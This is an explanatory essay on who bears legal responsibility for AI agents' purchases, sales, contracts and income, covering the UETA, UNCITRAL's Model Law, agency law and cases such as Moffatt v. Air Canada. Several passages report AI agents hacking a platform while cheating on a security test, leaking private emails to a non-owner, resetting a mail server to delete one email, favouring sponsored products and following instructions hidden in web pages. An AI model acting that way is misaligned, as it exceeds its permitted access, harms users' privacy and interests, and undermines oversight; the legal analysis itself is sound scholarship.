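# Holding people answerable for what autonomous AI agents buy, sell and earn

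## Why an AI agent's transactions need a person behind them

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as buying or contracting, with little human direction. A user might ask one for the cheapest refundable flight to Denver, and the agent will search, choose, fill in the passenger's details and pay. Others run for weeks on looser instructions, taking in customers' money and spending it. A purchase creates a debt, a sale creates a duty to deliver what the seller promised, and income usually creates a tax bill. But no legal system treats an AI agent as a person whom a customer could sue or a government could tax. Someone else has to bear these obligations, and the law has not fully settled who.

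### What AI agents buy, sell and sign

Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, which summarizes research by Visa and the data firm Artemis, divides agent commerce into two kinds. In the first, an agent shops for a person, booking flights or managing subscriptions at consumer prices and on ordinary cards. In the second, software pays other software, often for a single request to a data provider or a small amount of computing time, and the price is usually well under a dollar.

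Shopping by AI agents is growing very fast from almost nothing. *Agentic BFCM* (2026), from Forter, a firm that screens online orders for fraud, counts only orders in which an agent did everything from finding the product to paying. From Thanksgiving to Cyber Monday 2026, there were 197 times as many as in the 2025 peak season. The multiple is so large mostly because agents placed so few orders in 2025, and it covers only the merchants in Forter's network. The average agent order was $218, against $98 for a direct purchase, and in the week of November 23 more than half of agent orders came from Muse, which Meta launched only in September. Americans spent $15.6 billion online on Cyber Monday alone, according to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026). Adobe also reports a 91% rise in AI traffic to US retail sites, but that figure counts people who clicked a link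 in an AI tool, not orders placed by agents.

Payments between programs are easier to count, because many happen on public blockchains, but they are harder to interpret. The most widely used method is x402, a protocol in which a server answers a request with a price, the buyer's software signs a payment in stablecoins (digital tokens pegged to a currency, here the dollar), and an intermediary posts it to the chain. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, counted 136.7 million such payments on one blockchain over 280 days, worth $44.1 million. About 85% of the payments were circular or moved between linked wallets. The independent trade was worth somewhere between $188,000 and $20.3 million.

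Much of what remains may not involve AI agents. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-tracing firm TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) filtered x402 payments on three chains down to $25.6 million of likely commerce and estimated that 0.6% to 7.5% of it, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million, came from agents. Hodge concedes that the test may miss agents that repeatedly pay one service the same price, but this half of the market is tiny in dollars for now. The range is wide because the blockchain record does not show who controls a payment, and a simple script leaves the same trace as an AI agent. Researchers could not tell whose money it was, and a cheated counterparty would start with the same record.

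To spend anything, an agent needs a wallet, meaning funds or payment credentials that it can use without asking each time. Klungness, Rosenthal and colleagues, in *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, describe crypto wallets with spending limits written into their code, and a protocol led by Google in which the user signs a cryptographic "mandate" that records the instructions and the final approval of a purchase. Courts have not yet tested that kind of record.

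AI agents also make contracts, which the law has long allowed software to do. The US E-SIGN Act of 2000 defines "electronic agent" broadly enough, in the view of the law firm Baker McKenzie, to cover today's AI agents. Under the Act, a contract does not fail merely because an electronic agent formed it, but this protection applies only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound." A model law for countries to adopt, written by the UN's trade-law commission, UNCITRAL, also allows automated systems to form and perform contracts, whether or not their behavior is predictable.

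### Persons, principals and two kinds of agent

A legal person is a human being or an entity, such as a company, that can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. States had to create this status. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, trace legal identity to the growth of trade and cities, when people began dealing with strangers. The Qin rulers of China imposed surnames to tax and conscript people, and in Athens only men on the citizen register could own land or go to court over a contract. Today a firm has to register with a US state before it can sue and be sued in that state's courts, which is part of why others are willing to deal with it. Hadfield and Koh point out that AI agents have no equivalent.

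Some people are trying to replace the person behind an agent with a record of the agent's reputation. ERC-8004, live since January 2026, is a set of public blockchain registries where anyone can list an AI agent and its customers can rate it. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined every rating on three blockchains up to May 2026. Between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the chain, showed signs of faking ratings in coordination with other accounts. Making or ruining a reputation cost about five cents on one chain and less than half a cent on the other two. A rating system that cheap to forge gives a defrauded customer very little help, and it can't collect tax.

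So the search goes back to a person. A principal is the person on whose behalf an agent acts. In law, an agent is a person with power to act for another, like a broker who signs for a client. That power, called authority, is actual if the principal granted it and apparent if outsiders reasonably inferred it from the principal's own conduct. An AI agent is software and so cannot be a legal agent in this sense, though some lawyers want to treat it as if it were.

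Three parties may stand behind an AI agent: the user it acts for, the operator that runs it, and the developer that builds it. When a traveler books through a travel site's assistant, the traveler is the user, the site is the operator, and the AI company that built the assistant is the developer. One person can also fill all three roles, as when a programmer builds and runs an agent to sell her own photographs.

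People also often confuse identification, attribution and liability. Identification means finding out who is behind the agent, which is a matter of fact. Attribution is a legal rule that treats an act as the act of a particular person. Liability is having to answer for the consequences, usually in money. A shop may know who owns the agent that placed an order and still lose in court, because the agent had no authority to place it and the law therefore does not attribute the order to the owner. A court may hold that a sale was the seller's own act and still award nothing, because the seller did everything it promised. A rule that makes "whoever owns the wallet" liable is clear, but it is useless if nobody knows who the owner is.

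### Four links between an act and a payment

To recover money lost on a deal with an AI agent, a client has to connect the act to a specific agent, the agent to a person, the person to a legal duty, and the duty to assets that a court can reach. If any of these connections is missing, the client recovers nothing.

It is often hard to connect an act to the agent that performed it. Forter found that 80% of agent orders in the week of November 23 went through the store's own web pages, where the agent clicks and types much as a shopper would, so the store may never notice that it dealt with software. Delegation makes this harder. In *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, Farrar (2026) quotes Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who describes how an AI agent might spread a single task across thousands of subagents, until no human can easily reconstruct who decided what.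 One remedy is to make agents prove their identity every time they act. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a design for a national identity system in China, includes such a proof and a separate procedure for tracing the agent to its principal.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) calls that second step, from agent to person, "thin identity." It argues that a court can't ask whether somebody was careless until it knows which AI acted and which human sent it. Licensing depends on the same link, since a patient who wants a licensed medical agent has to be able to tie the one on the screen to a licensed provider. Today that link is weak. Xiong and colleagues found that of the more than 170,000 agents on the ERC-8004 registries, only 3% to 15%, depending on the chain, had a valid registration file and a live service, and Hodge notes that nobody checks the claims of ownership. Even a good record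 can point to the wrong person. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* recognizes the possibility of a "straw principal," a real and identifiable person who is not the one responsible.

Software can escape its past more easily than people can. A human fraudster has one face and one body, but *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) observes that an agent under sanction could copy itself and obtain new credentials, much as a "phoenix company" folds to shed its debts and reopens under another name. The worst case is an ownerless agent, which keeps operating and earning with no traceable owner, so its transactions cannot be linked to a person.

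Once the person behind an agent is found, the law must still determine what that person owes. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists questions the law must be able to answer for every act, including whether the person behind the agent had authority to do it, whether that person had legal capacity, and who is liable for how much. Hadfield and Koh point out that few legal regimes make people liable for what they could neither foresee nor avoid, and that a principal is normally liable only for acts within a legal agent's authority. These rules are hard to apply to AI agents, whose instructions are getting vaguer. Hadfield and Koh's example is "go make $1 million," which leaves unclear how much authority the agent has. Visa asks whether the user, the platform, the model's developer or the merchant should be responsible when an agent buys the wrong thing, but offers no answer. Tax is a different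 kind of duty because it is owed even when nobody has done anything wrong.

Finally, the person behind the agent must be able to pay. A person with too few reachable assets to pay what a court could order is judgment-proof, and even a perfect judgment against them is worth very little. Roman law faced a similar problem with slaves who traded for their owners. It limited the owner's liability to the value of a fund called the *peculium*. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* suggests a digital counterpart, in which agents would have to carry registered capital or insurance. With such a cap, the other party knows how much there is to collect, but whoever suffers a larger loss bears the rest.

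*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* finds that closely monitoring agents and restricting what they can do are useful but cannot replace a responsible person, because detecting a harm does not establish who is responsible for it, and no preventive system catches everything. That seems right, since somebody has to deal with the harms that get through.

### Dana's translation business

Dana, who lives in Ohio, runs an AI agent that has $20,000 in its wallet and sells translations to clients at home and abroad. When a job needs skills it lacks, it hires other AI agents and pays them from the wallet. A software company built the agent, but Dana operates it and it acts for her. She set it a general goal and does not review individual jobs. In a year it earns $50,000. In one job that year, it delivers a faulty translation of a contract, and the client loses $300,000 by relying on it.

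It is unclear whom the client's agreement binds. Dana never read it, and the client may have believed it was dealing with a human translator. The error may have come from an agent that Dana's agent hired, whose operator nobody can name.

Who owes the tax on the $50,000? Some of the clients are in other countries, and part of the money went to other agents, whose owners may also have earned taxable income.

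Even if the wallet still held its original $20,000 and all of the year's income, the $70,000 total would cover less than a quarter of the client's loss. The rest would have to come from Dana's own property or from someone else, or the client would not recover it. The client's chances of recovering it depend a good deal on whether Dana is a homeowner with insurance or a student with an overdraft, and on whether the name on the wallet is really hers.

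### Six views and what divides them

Lawyers, regulators and technologists have put forward six main answers.

- An AI agent is a tool, so whatever it does counts as its user's own act, as if Dana had typed the translation herself.
- Agency law, the rules on when a legal agent binds a principal, can govern AI agents too, with some adaptation.
- Whoever handles the payment, such as a marketplace or wallet provider, should withhold the tax and answer if things go wrong.
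- Every AI agent should have a named human being on file who is accountable for it.
- The law should make the AI agent itself a legal person, with its own property and its own debts.
- AI agents should act through companies, which are legal persons already, with human owners behind them.

Most of these fix one or two of the links and assume the others hold. Treating Dana's agent as her tool settles her legal duty, but helps the client only if the client can find her. A register gives the client a name but leaves open what that person owes and whether she can pay. A payment company is easy to find and usually solvent, but it did not make the translation.

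The disagreement comes down to three questions: whether anyone can find the person behind an agent when that person wants to stay hidden, whether a court or a tax office can make that person pay, and who should bear a loss that nobody intended. The third is partly a question of fairness. Dana meant no harm, the client did nothing foolish, and agents sometimes go beyond what anyone asked of them, as OpenAI's did in July 2026 when they hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a security test.

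## The view that an agent's acts are its user's acts

Many lawyers think existing law already covers AI agents, because an agent is a tool and whoever uses a tool answers for what it does. On this view, when Dana's agent accepts a translation job, Dana has accepted it. A court can then treat any dispute as one between two people and apply the ordinary rules on contracts, mistakes and damages.

The practical case for this view is strong. A shop cannot see the instructions behind an order. If buyers could cancel whenever an agent had misread their instructions, the shop would have to confirm every order with a human, and there would be little point in using agents. The buyer chose the agent, wrote the instructions, could have capped the spending, and keeps the benefit when the agent finds a bargain. It seems fair that the buyer should also pay for the bad orders, and a buyer who expects to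 pay for them has a reason to set a cap.

Special rules for agents would also invite abuse. If contracts made by software carried weaker duties, a seller could reduce its duties by using software to make its sales. UNCITRAL makes a milder argument for keeping one body of law. It wants to avoid "dual regimes" in which the requirements depend on whether a human took part.

### What the American statutes provide

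American lawmakers settled much of this before AI agents existed. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws wrote the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA) in 1999 as a model statute, and every state but New York has adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer. Under section 14, the "electronic agents" of two parties can form a contract even if no human knew of it or saw the terms. A contract normally requires each side to intend one, and the drafters explain in their comments that this intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine."

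Section 9 attributes an electronic record, such as an order, to a person if it was that person's act, and the drafters count the acts of a person's electronic agent, "i.e., the tool," as the person's own. In one of their examples, a computer programmed to reorder stock sends out a purchase order in its owner's name. The order is the owner's, just as if an employee with authority had typed it. The other side may use any evidence to prove that the order was the owner's act, including evidence from a security procedure such as a cryptographic key, which it may need if the owner claims that a hacker sent the order.

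The UETA gives much less protection to a user whose own agent makes a mistake. Proskauer imagines a shopper who asks for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians" dog food and an agent that orders 101 two-packs. Section 10 lets an individual undo a mistaken order only if the individual made the error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent and that agent offered no chance to correct it. The individual must also report the error promptly, return the goods and not have benefited from them.

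The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* reads section 10 as letting people undo purchases made by their own shopping agents when the agent has no confirmation step. The drafters' comments do not support that reading, because they limit the right to human errors and leave most software errors to the general law of mistake. Under that law, the dog-food buyer would usually have to show that the shop had reason to know something was wrong, or that enforcing the order would be grossly unfair.

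The federal E-SIGN Act adds little, because its clause on electronic agents gives no test for when an agent's act is "legally attributable" to a person. Congress also let states that adopt the UETA follow that act instead of E-SIGN, so the clause matters most in New York, whose own electronic-signature statute does not mention electronic agents.

### The UNCITRAL Model Law, article by article

UNCITRAL's Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024, applies this view to AI. The official guide describes automated systems as "tools with no independent will or legal personality." UNCITRAL deliberately avoided the word "autonomous," which might imply that the software has a will of its own.

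If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing a system's acts, such as the rules of a trading platform, Article 7 applies that procedure. Otherwise, it attributes the act to "the person who uses the system for that purpose." UNCITRAL explains that this is the person with the strongest link to the act, judged from circumstances such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who gained from the result. That person need not have known what the system was doing.

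The third paragraph of article 7 matters most for AI agents, because under it an unexpected outcome is not by itself a reason to deny attribution. Suppose Dana's agent normally charges about $2,000 to translate a contract and one day offers to do it for $2. The offer is still attributed to Dana. Paragraph 4 leaves the question of whether she has to honor it to other law, including the law of mistake.

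Article 8 offers one answer, though UNCITRAL made it optional because a special rule might interfere with national contract law. The client may not rely on the $2 offer under this article if Dana could not reasonably have expected it and the client knew, or should have known, that she did not expect it. A price of $2 for a $2,000 job probably meets both conditions. A price of $1,500 would not, even if it surprised Dana, because a client could take it for a discount. The article covers programming errors and outside interference as well as odd behavior by AI, and the parties can agree on a different rule.

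No state appears to have enacted the Model Law. The status table UNCITRAL (2026) issued in April does not list it, though a state could have enacted it without telling the commission. By 2024, more than 90 states had enacted UNCITRAL's 1996 law on electronic commerce. For now, the newer law binds no court, but it shows how trade lawyers from many countries think the question should be answered.

### Two disputes over what a machine did

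The best-known ruling on the question is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), a small claim decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt had booked a flight in November 2022 after a grandmother's death. The chatbot on Air Canada's website suggested that a traveler could buy a ticket first and apply for the cheaper bereavement fare afterward. Air Canada did not allow that, and the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy. Moffatt asked for the difference in fare, about C$880.

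Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions," and called it "a remarkable submission," as the Canadian law firm Lerners recounts. The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Rivers found negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care and carelessly gave out wrong information, and Moffatt lost money by relying on it. Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

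The decision settles less than people often assume, because the tribunal's rulings do not bind other courts and the chatbot neither bought nor sold anything. The claim was for careless misinformation, so Rivers did not have to decide whether a chatbot can commit a company to a contract. A company that could show it had tested its chatbot carefully might have had a defense, even though the chatbot's words counted as the company's. The Canadian technology lawyer Sookman (2024) considers the ruling an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

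Far more money was at stake in *Quoine v. B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020. B2C2 traded on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange through a program that based its prices on the exchange's order book. Its programmer had included a fallback price of about 10 bitcoin per ether for when the book held too few orders. In April 2017 a fault on Quoine's side emptied much of the book, and B2C2's program offered ether at that price, about 250 times the market rate. At the same time, Quoine's software was closing the positions of customers who had traded with borrowed funds, and it bought ether for them at whatever price was on offer. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, then worth more than $3.5 million. Quoine canceled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

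Quoine argued that the trades were void for mistake, since no buyer would knowingly pay such a price and B2C2 must have known that. No person on either side had watched the trades happen, so the court asked what B2C2's programmer had known and intended from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. It found that he had not meant the fallback price to exploit a trading partner's mistake. The majority also thought that the buyers had been wrong about how the exchange worked, whereas the doctrine requires a mistake about the terms of the deal. The judges held by four to one that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2, and they left the damages to be assessed later.

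Jonathan Mance, who dissented, would have asked whether a reasonable trader who learned of the trades would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. Article 8 of the Model Law is closer to this approach because it takes into account what the other side should have known, and the buyers might have won under it.

*Quoine* did not decide whether a program's trades are its user's acts, because nobody disputed that the trades were B2C2's. It also gives little guidance on AI agents. The trial judge stressed that B2C2's program was deterministic and did only what its programmer had written. He left open whose knowledge counts when software might be said to have a mind of its own.

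### California's bar on blaming the machine

A California statute would now bar Air Canada's argument. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

AB 316 removes the defense that the AI acted autonomously, but it creates no new liability. A plaintiff still has to prove the elements of an ordinary claim, and Baker McKenzie notes that defendants keep their other defenses, including evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. An operator can therefore still use the AI's autonomy to argue that no reasonable person would have foreseen what it did. The statute also does not allocate liability among defendants, so a user and a developer can each blame the other.

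### Rules written for predictable programs

The main objection to the tool view is that it developed for software that did what its programmers told it to do. The UETA was drafted on the assumption that an electronic agent could act only within "the technical strictures of its preset programming." Tracing the machine's act to its owner's intention made sense then, because somebody had decided in advance to order paper when stock fell below ten boxes. An AI agent told to "keep the office supplied" works out for itself what to buy, from whom and at what price, so nobody formed those intentions beforehand. The *Quoine* test does not help much either, because the people who trained the underlying model wrote no fallback price and have never heard of the buyer.

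Proskauer adds that the developer and the user may have different aims. Under the UETA's comments, the intention comes from the "programing and use" of the machine, as if the same person did both. But a developer could build a shopping agent that favors merchants it has deals with, even when they are not the best value. Treating such a purchase as purely the user's act understates the developer's responsibility.

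If an agent's acts were simply its user's, a customer's permission to log in to a shopping account would also cover the customer's agent. Baker McKenzie reports that a US federal district court provisionally rejected this argument when a major online marketplace sued the developer of an AI browser agent. The court barred the agent from the site, though by mid-2026 that order was on hold pending an appeal. However, the case concerns a site owner's right to exclude software, and a court could keep agents out of a shop and still make users pay for whatever their agents had bought there.

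Defenders of the tool view can point out that the UETA's drafters foresaw programs that would learn from experience and devise their own instructions, and wrote that courts might read the definition of an electronic agent accordingly, but the drafters did not explain whether such a reading should make users more or less responsible. A better reply is that a user can be responsible for an agent without predicting each thing it does. A user who gives an agent a credit card and a vague instruction has accepted a range of results, and the shop has not. The user needs protection only when a result falls far outside that range and the other side could see that something had gone wrong, and article 8 provides that protection. UNCITRAL considered a further rule, under which courts could infer a user's state of mind from the design of the system and the way the user had deployed it, but dropped the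 idea and left the matter to judges.

Businesses can also settle the question by contract. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, offer draft clauses for companies that trade through automated systems. They are preparing the clauses with UNCITRAL for the European Law Institute, which drafts model rules. The Institute has not yet approved the clauses. Under the basic clause, whoever uses a system bears the legal effects of its acts.

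The companies decide what counts as an "unexpected outcome" and what happens when one occurs. They can define it as an act outside the purposes in the contract, an act they could not reasonably have expected, or a departure from the user's settings. In some versions the user escapes responsibility automatically, in others only by giving prompt notice, and in one the two sides merely review the act together. A company that uses a system the contract does not allow may lose the right to claim that an outcome was unexpected.

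Some of these options give up the certainty that made the tool view attractive. Under article 8, the user escapes a deal only if the other side knew or should have known that the agent's act was unexpected. The draft clauses contain no such condition, so a supplier in good faith could lose a sale because the buyer's agent had strayed from settings the supplier never saw. One version also lets the user choose to stand by an unexpected deal, so the user could keep only the deals that turned out well. A well-advised supplier would refuse that version or charge for it. The clauses would need changes before anyone used them with consumers, and they affect only the companies that sign them.

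### Dana's contract

Ohio has adopted the UETA, so a court there would probably start with it. Under section 14, Dana's agent formed a contract when it accepted the client's job, even though Dana never saw the job. Under section 9, the acceptance counts as hers. The client's belief that the translator was human does not change that, although a false statement about it might give the client a separate claim. By the same reasoning, the fee is Dana's income.

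Whether Dana owes the $300,000 depends first on what her agent promised. If it guaranteed an accurate translation, she broke the contract no matter how careful she was. If it promised only reasonable care, the client would have to prove carelessness, perhaps by showing that she let the agent translate legal documents without review.

Dana could not avoid liability by calling the error unexpected. Even if Ohio had enacted the Model Law with its optional article 8, that article would not help her, because the client had no reason to suspect a mistake. Under article 10, a party that breaks a rule of law is not excused just because it used an automated system, and UNCITRAL means this to cover broken contracts as well. If the client could sue in California, AB 316 would stop Dana from pleading that the agent had acted on its own. She could still argue that nobody would have foreseen so large a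 loss from one translation job, or that the client should have had a lawyer check the document.

The error may have come from the agent that Dana's agent hired. That makes little difference to the client, because the finished translation was Dana's to deliver. But on the tool view, the hired agent's work was the act of whoever deployed it, so Dana may have a claim against that person for some or all of what she pays the client. She doesn't know who that person is, and she bears the loss until she finds out.

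## The view that agency law can govern AI agents

People have long used brokers, buyers and employees to make deals for them, and courts have spent centuries working out when those deals bind the person represented. The resulting body of rules, agency law, seems a natural fit for AI agents because it covers intermediaries who use their own judgment and sometimes misuse it. Some scholars would apply it to AI agents with a few changes, while others think it cannot work when the agent is not a person.

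### How one person's act binds another

American judges often take the rules of agency from the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), which summarizes court-made law but is not itself binding. Under the Restatement, agency begins when one party, the principal, shows that it wants another, the agent, to act on its behalf and under its control, and the agent agrees. The agent then owes the principal loyalty. The parties rarely need a written contract. Deborah DeMott, a Duke University law professor who led the drafting of the Restatement, explains in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law* that a court looks at how the relationship works, whatever the parties call it.

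Suppose Dana employed a human manager, Ben, in place of her AI agent. Ben has actual authority to do what he reasonably believes Dana wants, judging by what she has told and shown him. If she tells him to take on translation work, he can accept a job and buy the dictionary it requires. If she privately tells him to refuse legal documents, he has no actual authority to accept one. He may still have apparent authority if the client reasonably believes he can accept the job. That belief must come from something Dana did, such as giving Ben the title of manager, and not from his own assurances.

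DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* contrasts two cases. In the first, a railroad sold scrap railcars to a man who wrote from a company's email address, and his check for about $115,757 bounced. The company had given him the address but no job, and the court refused to make it pay. The court reasoned that otherwise a night watchman with a company address could sign the same contracts as the president. In the second, Thomas Edison's recording company sent an agent to hire singers for recitals that would show off its records. It had privately told him to promise them payment only out of each recital's revenue. He promised to pay them whatever the revenue, as was normal in the music business, and the company had to honor the promise. A company that puts an AI agent in charge of quoting prices looks more like Edison's company than the one that provided the email address.

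A principal can also approve an unauthorized deal afterward, which lawyers call ratification. The contract then binds the principal as if the agent had been authorized from the start. According to the case notes in Justia's *CACI No. 3710. Ratification*, a California jury instruction, the principal must know all the material facts and cannot keep the benefits of a deal while refusing its burdens. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third of Agency* (2018) describes a case in which a company had not ratified its marketing agent's unlawful text messages, because it neither knew of the violation nor had information that would have led a reasonable person to investigate. By that reasoning, a user who never reads an AI agent's records will rarely ratify anything.

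Human agents can be liable too. Ben would be liable for his own fraud or carelessness even while working for Dana, and if he signed a contract without authority, he would usually owe the client damages himself. Ham's *Breach of Warranty of Authority* explains that he could avoid those damages by warning the client that he did not vouch for his authority, or by showing that the client actually knew he had none. An AI agent cannot owe damages, so if courts applied the limits on authority to AI agents and changed nothing else, a client whose deal fell outside those limits could lose the claim against the principal and have no agent to sue.

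Agency law has different rules for harm than for contracts. An employer is vicariously liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their employment, meaning that it must pay even if it did nothing wrong itself. The main exception, which courts call a "frolic," is conduct that the employee did not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. Principals are also liable for their own carelessness in choosing, training or supervising an agent. DeMott gives the example of a burglar-alarm company that hired a known violent felon as a door-to-door salesman, who then kidnapped a prospective customer.

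### Computer programs under the Restatement

Under the Restatement, only a person can be a principal or an agent. An official comment adds that, "at present," programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them." Kleinberger (2011), who wrote an agency textbook, also denies that a program can be an agent, even when it serves as a go-between. In *Governing AI Agents*, the law professor Noam Kolt (2026) points out that "at present" leaves room for change. The drafters cited only one article for their position and ignored earlier scholars who had argued the opposite.

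DeMott compares an electronic agent to a typewriter or a fax machine. If the agent malfunctions, even in a way that nobody anticipated, its user is as responsible as the user of any other faulty device, and cannot treat the malfunction as an employee's frolic.

A court that strictly followed the Restatement would therefore adopt the tool view. Treating the AI agent as an employee could even help the user, who could argue that the agent had acted on its own. If that argument succeeded, whoever had dealt with the agent would bear the loss. Advocates of agency law have to explain which of its rules they would keep.

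### The case for adapting the rules

Agency law is most useful for understanding the relationship between an AI agent and its user. Tools owe their owners no duties, so the tool view has no rules on what an agent should tell its user or whose interests it should serve. Kolt uses agency law and the economics of delegation to work out what can go wrong, without claiming that AI agents are legal agents.

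Users may be unable to tell whether a general AI assistant can handle a specialized task, or afterward whether it did the task well. A human agent must tell the principal the facts that matter, but Kolt notes that nobody can yet reliably determine what an AI agent "knows." This makes it hard to decide what the agent should have disclosed.

Vague instructions also leave the agent with much discretion. Under the Restatement, a human agent must read instructions as the principal would reasonably mean them and sometimes ask for clarification. An AI agent told only to make $1 million in online retail has to choose the platform, the products and the customers. Kolt suggests training AI agents to be uncertain about what their users want, so that they ask more often.

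Because of the duty of loyalty, a principal does not have to list every way an agent might betray the principal's trust. Kolt thinks users of AI agents need similar protection, since the companies that build the agents have commercial interests of their own. An agent might, for instance, use a customer's confidential information for marketing without the software having any selfish motive.

But Kolt doubts that the usual ways of keeping agents honest will work. Commissions and bonuses do not motivate software. A developer could design an agent to pursue its own wealth, but that would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Bonuses also do not fix incompetence, which causes many failures. Close monitoring is expensive when an agent makes thousands of quick decisions, and it defeats the purpose of delegating. Other AI agents could do the monitoring, but they can fail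 in the same ways. Penalizing the software itself raises further difficulties, so Kolt would place liability on the people and companies who design, operate and use it.

Courts applying agency law would also have to judge AI agents that may have no intentions. Whether Ben had authority depends on what he reasonably believed, and whether he committed fraud depends on what he knew. According to Kolt's summary, *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), by the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, argues that courts can ascribe intentions to an AI agent and apply objective standards, which compare conduct with what a reasonable person would have done. A court could then ask how a reasonable manager would have understood Dana's instructions, without having to determine what her software believed. Ayres and Balkin add that people should not get a lower duty of care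 by replacing a human agent with an AI agent. Otherwise, Dana could reduce her liability by replacing Ben with software.

Other scholars would build legal duties into the agent. In a 2023 *Science* article that Kolt quotes, Daniel Gervais and John Nay expect that an agent with a deeper understanding of law could handle most everyday situations, though ambiguous cases would still need a human court. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and several coauthors to put legal duties directly on AI agents without necessarily making them legal persons. Such a duty would give a court a standard for judging what the agent did, but someone else would still have to pay.

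Christina Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, thinks that agency law overlooks the developer. Lee calls developers "shadow principals" because they keep influencing the agent through design choices that the user cannot see, even though the user appears to be its only principal. One example is a shopping agent that steers its user toward the developer's retail partners.

Agency law is strict about conflicts of interest when the agent is human. A buyer's agent may not take a secret commission from a seller, and an agent who acts for both sides must tell each of them and deal fairly with both. Neither rule applies to the shopping agent's developer, because the developer is not the user's agent, and the software cannot owe a duty of loyalty. Lee would keep that duty but rework it to account for shadow principals. This seems the most useful of these adaptations, because the developer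 is a company that a user can identify and sue, and the tool view has no comparable duty. It would not help a shop that has lost money on an agent's order, since the duty protects the user.

### Objections to the analogy

Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that the analogy fails because agency law assumes one principal who instructs one agent. But the firm that trained the model, the firm that hosts it, the developer of the finished product and the user all shape an AI agent's behavior. Outsiders can too, by hiding instructions in a web page or document the agent reads. A seller can try to bribe a human agent such as Ben, but cannot control him with hidden instructions.

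Cheong and colleagues also collect evidence that current agents would keep breaching a legal agent's duties. On loyalty, they cite Wu and colleagues (2026), who tested 23 language models and found that most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. They also count as disloyal the agents in a study by Shapira and colleagues (2026) that handed over 124 emails, including bank details and medical records, after someone other than the owner called the request urgent. On the duty of care, they point to another agent in the same study, which reset an entire mail server to delete one email. Agents are also poor at forecasting what a job will cost their users. The computing a model used on the same coding task varied by up to 30 times between runs.

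Those failures are good reasons not to trust an AI agent with the discretion that people give a lawyer or broker. They are weaker reasons to reject the duties, since human agents break them too, and the duty gives the principal a claim when they do. The harder problem is finding someone to hold to the duty. Adrian McCullagh of the University of Queensland argues, according to Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026), that AI systems lack legal personality and so cannot give legal assent, take on duties of loyalty or bear responsibility. Without assent, the relationship the Restatement defines never forms. McCullagh is also concerned that some victims of hacked agents have no remedy under existing law, because developers and deployers are normally liable only if their own conduct, such as poor security, contributed to the risk. McCullagh suggests considering strict liability,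 which does not depend on fault, or compulsory insurance.

Cheong and colleagues further object that vicarious liability does not fit AI agents. Courts ask whether an employee was serving a personal purpose, and drunkenness on the job may fall within a sailor's employment but not a truck driver's. An AI agent does not get drunk or run personal errands. Courts could instead ask whether the agent was doing something connected with the job its user gave it. But an agent that cheats on a security test by breaking into another company's computers is arguably still doing its job, so this question would not settle every case either.

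Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, instead treat agency law as a list of harms to prevent and look to software engineering for most of the prevention. Much online trade runs through application programming interfaces, or APIs, which let one program request only what another is set up to provide, so a shop can refuse an order for a thousand pizzas regardless of why the customer's agent placed it. Desai and Riedl would also train agents to respect their users' interests and the duty of loyalty, which they find missing from current computer science. They would have agents explain their plans before acting, so that users can stop mistakes, and explain their actions afterward, so that users can reverse them.

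These precautions are sensible because they can stop a bad order before it leads to a lawsuit. But most of the agent orders that Forter counted came through shops' ordinary web pages, and a shop can't apply limits meant for agents if it doesn't know it is dealing with one. The precautions also don't settle who pays for the mistakes they fail to prevent. Desai and Riedl mention a business owner who chose to honor prices that an AI customer service agent had misquoted. If the owner had refused, the customer would have needed a legal rule to settle the dispute.

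### Treating the company behind the software as the agent

A company can be a legal agent even though its software cannot. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier version of the work by Cheong and colleagues, imagines a literary agency called LitAI that uses AI agents to pitch manuscripts to publishers. The paper concludes that the AI agents cannot be LitAI's subagents, because a subagent must be personally liable to the author and put the author first. The only workable reading is that LitAI is the author's agent and is responsible for everything its software does.

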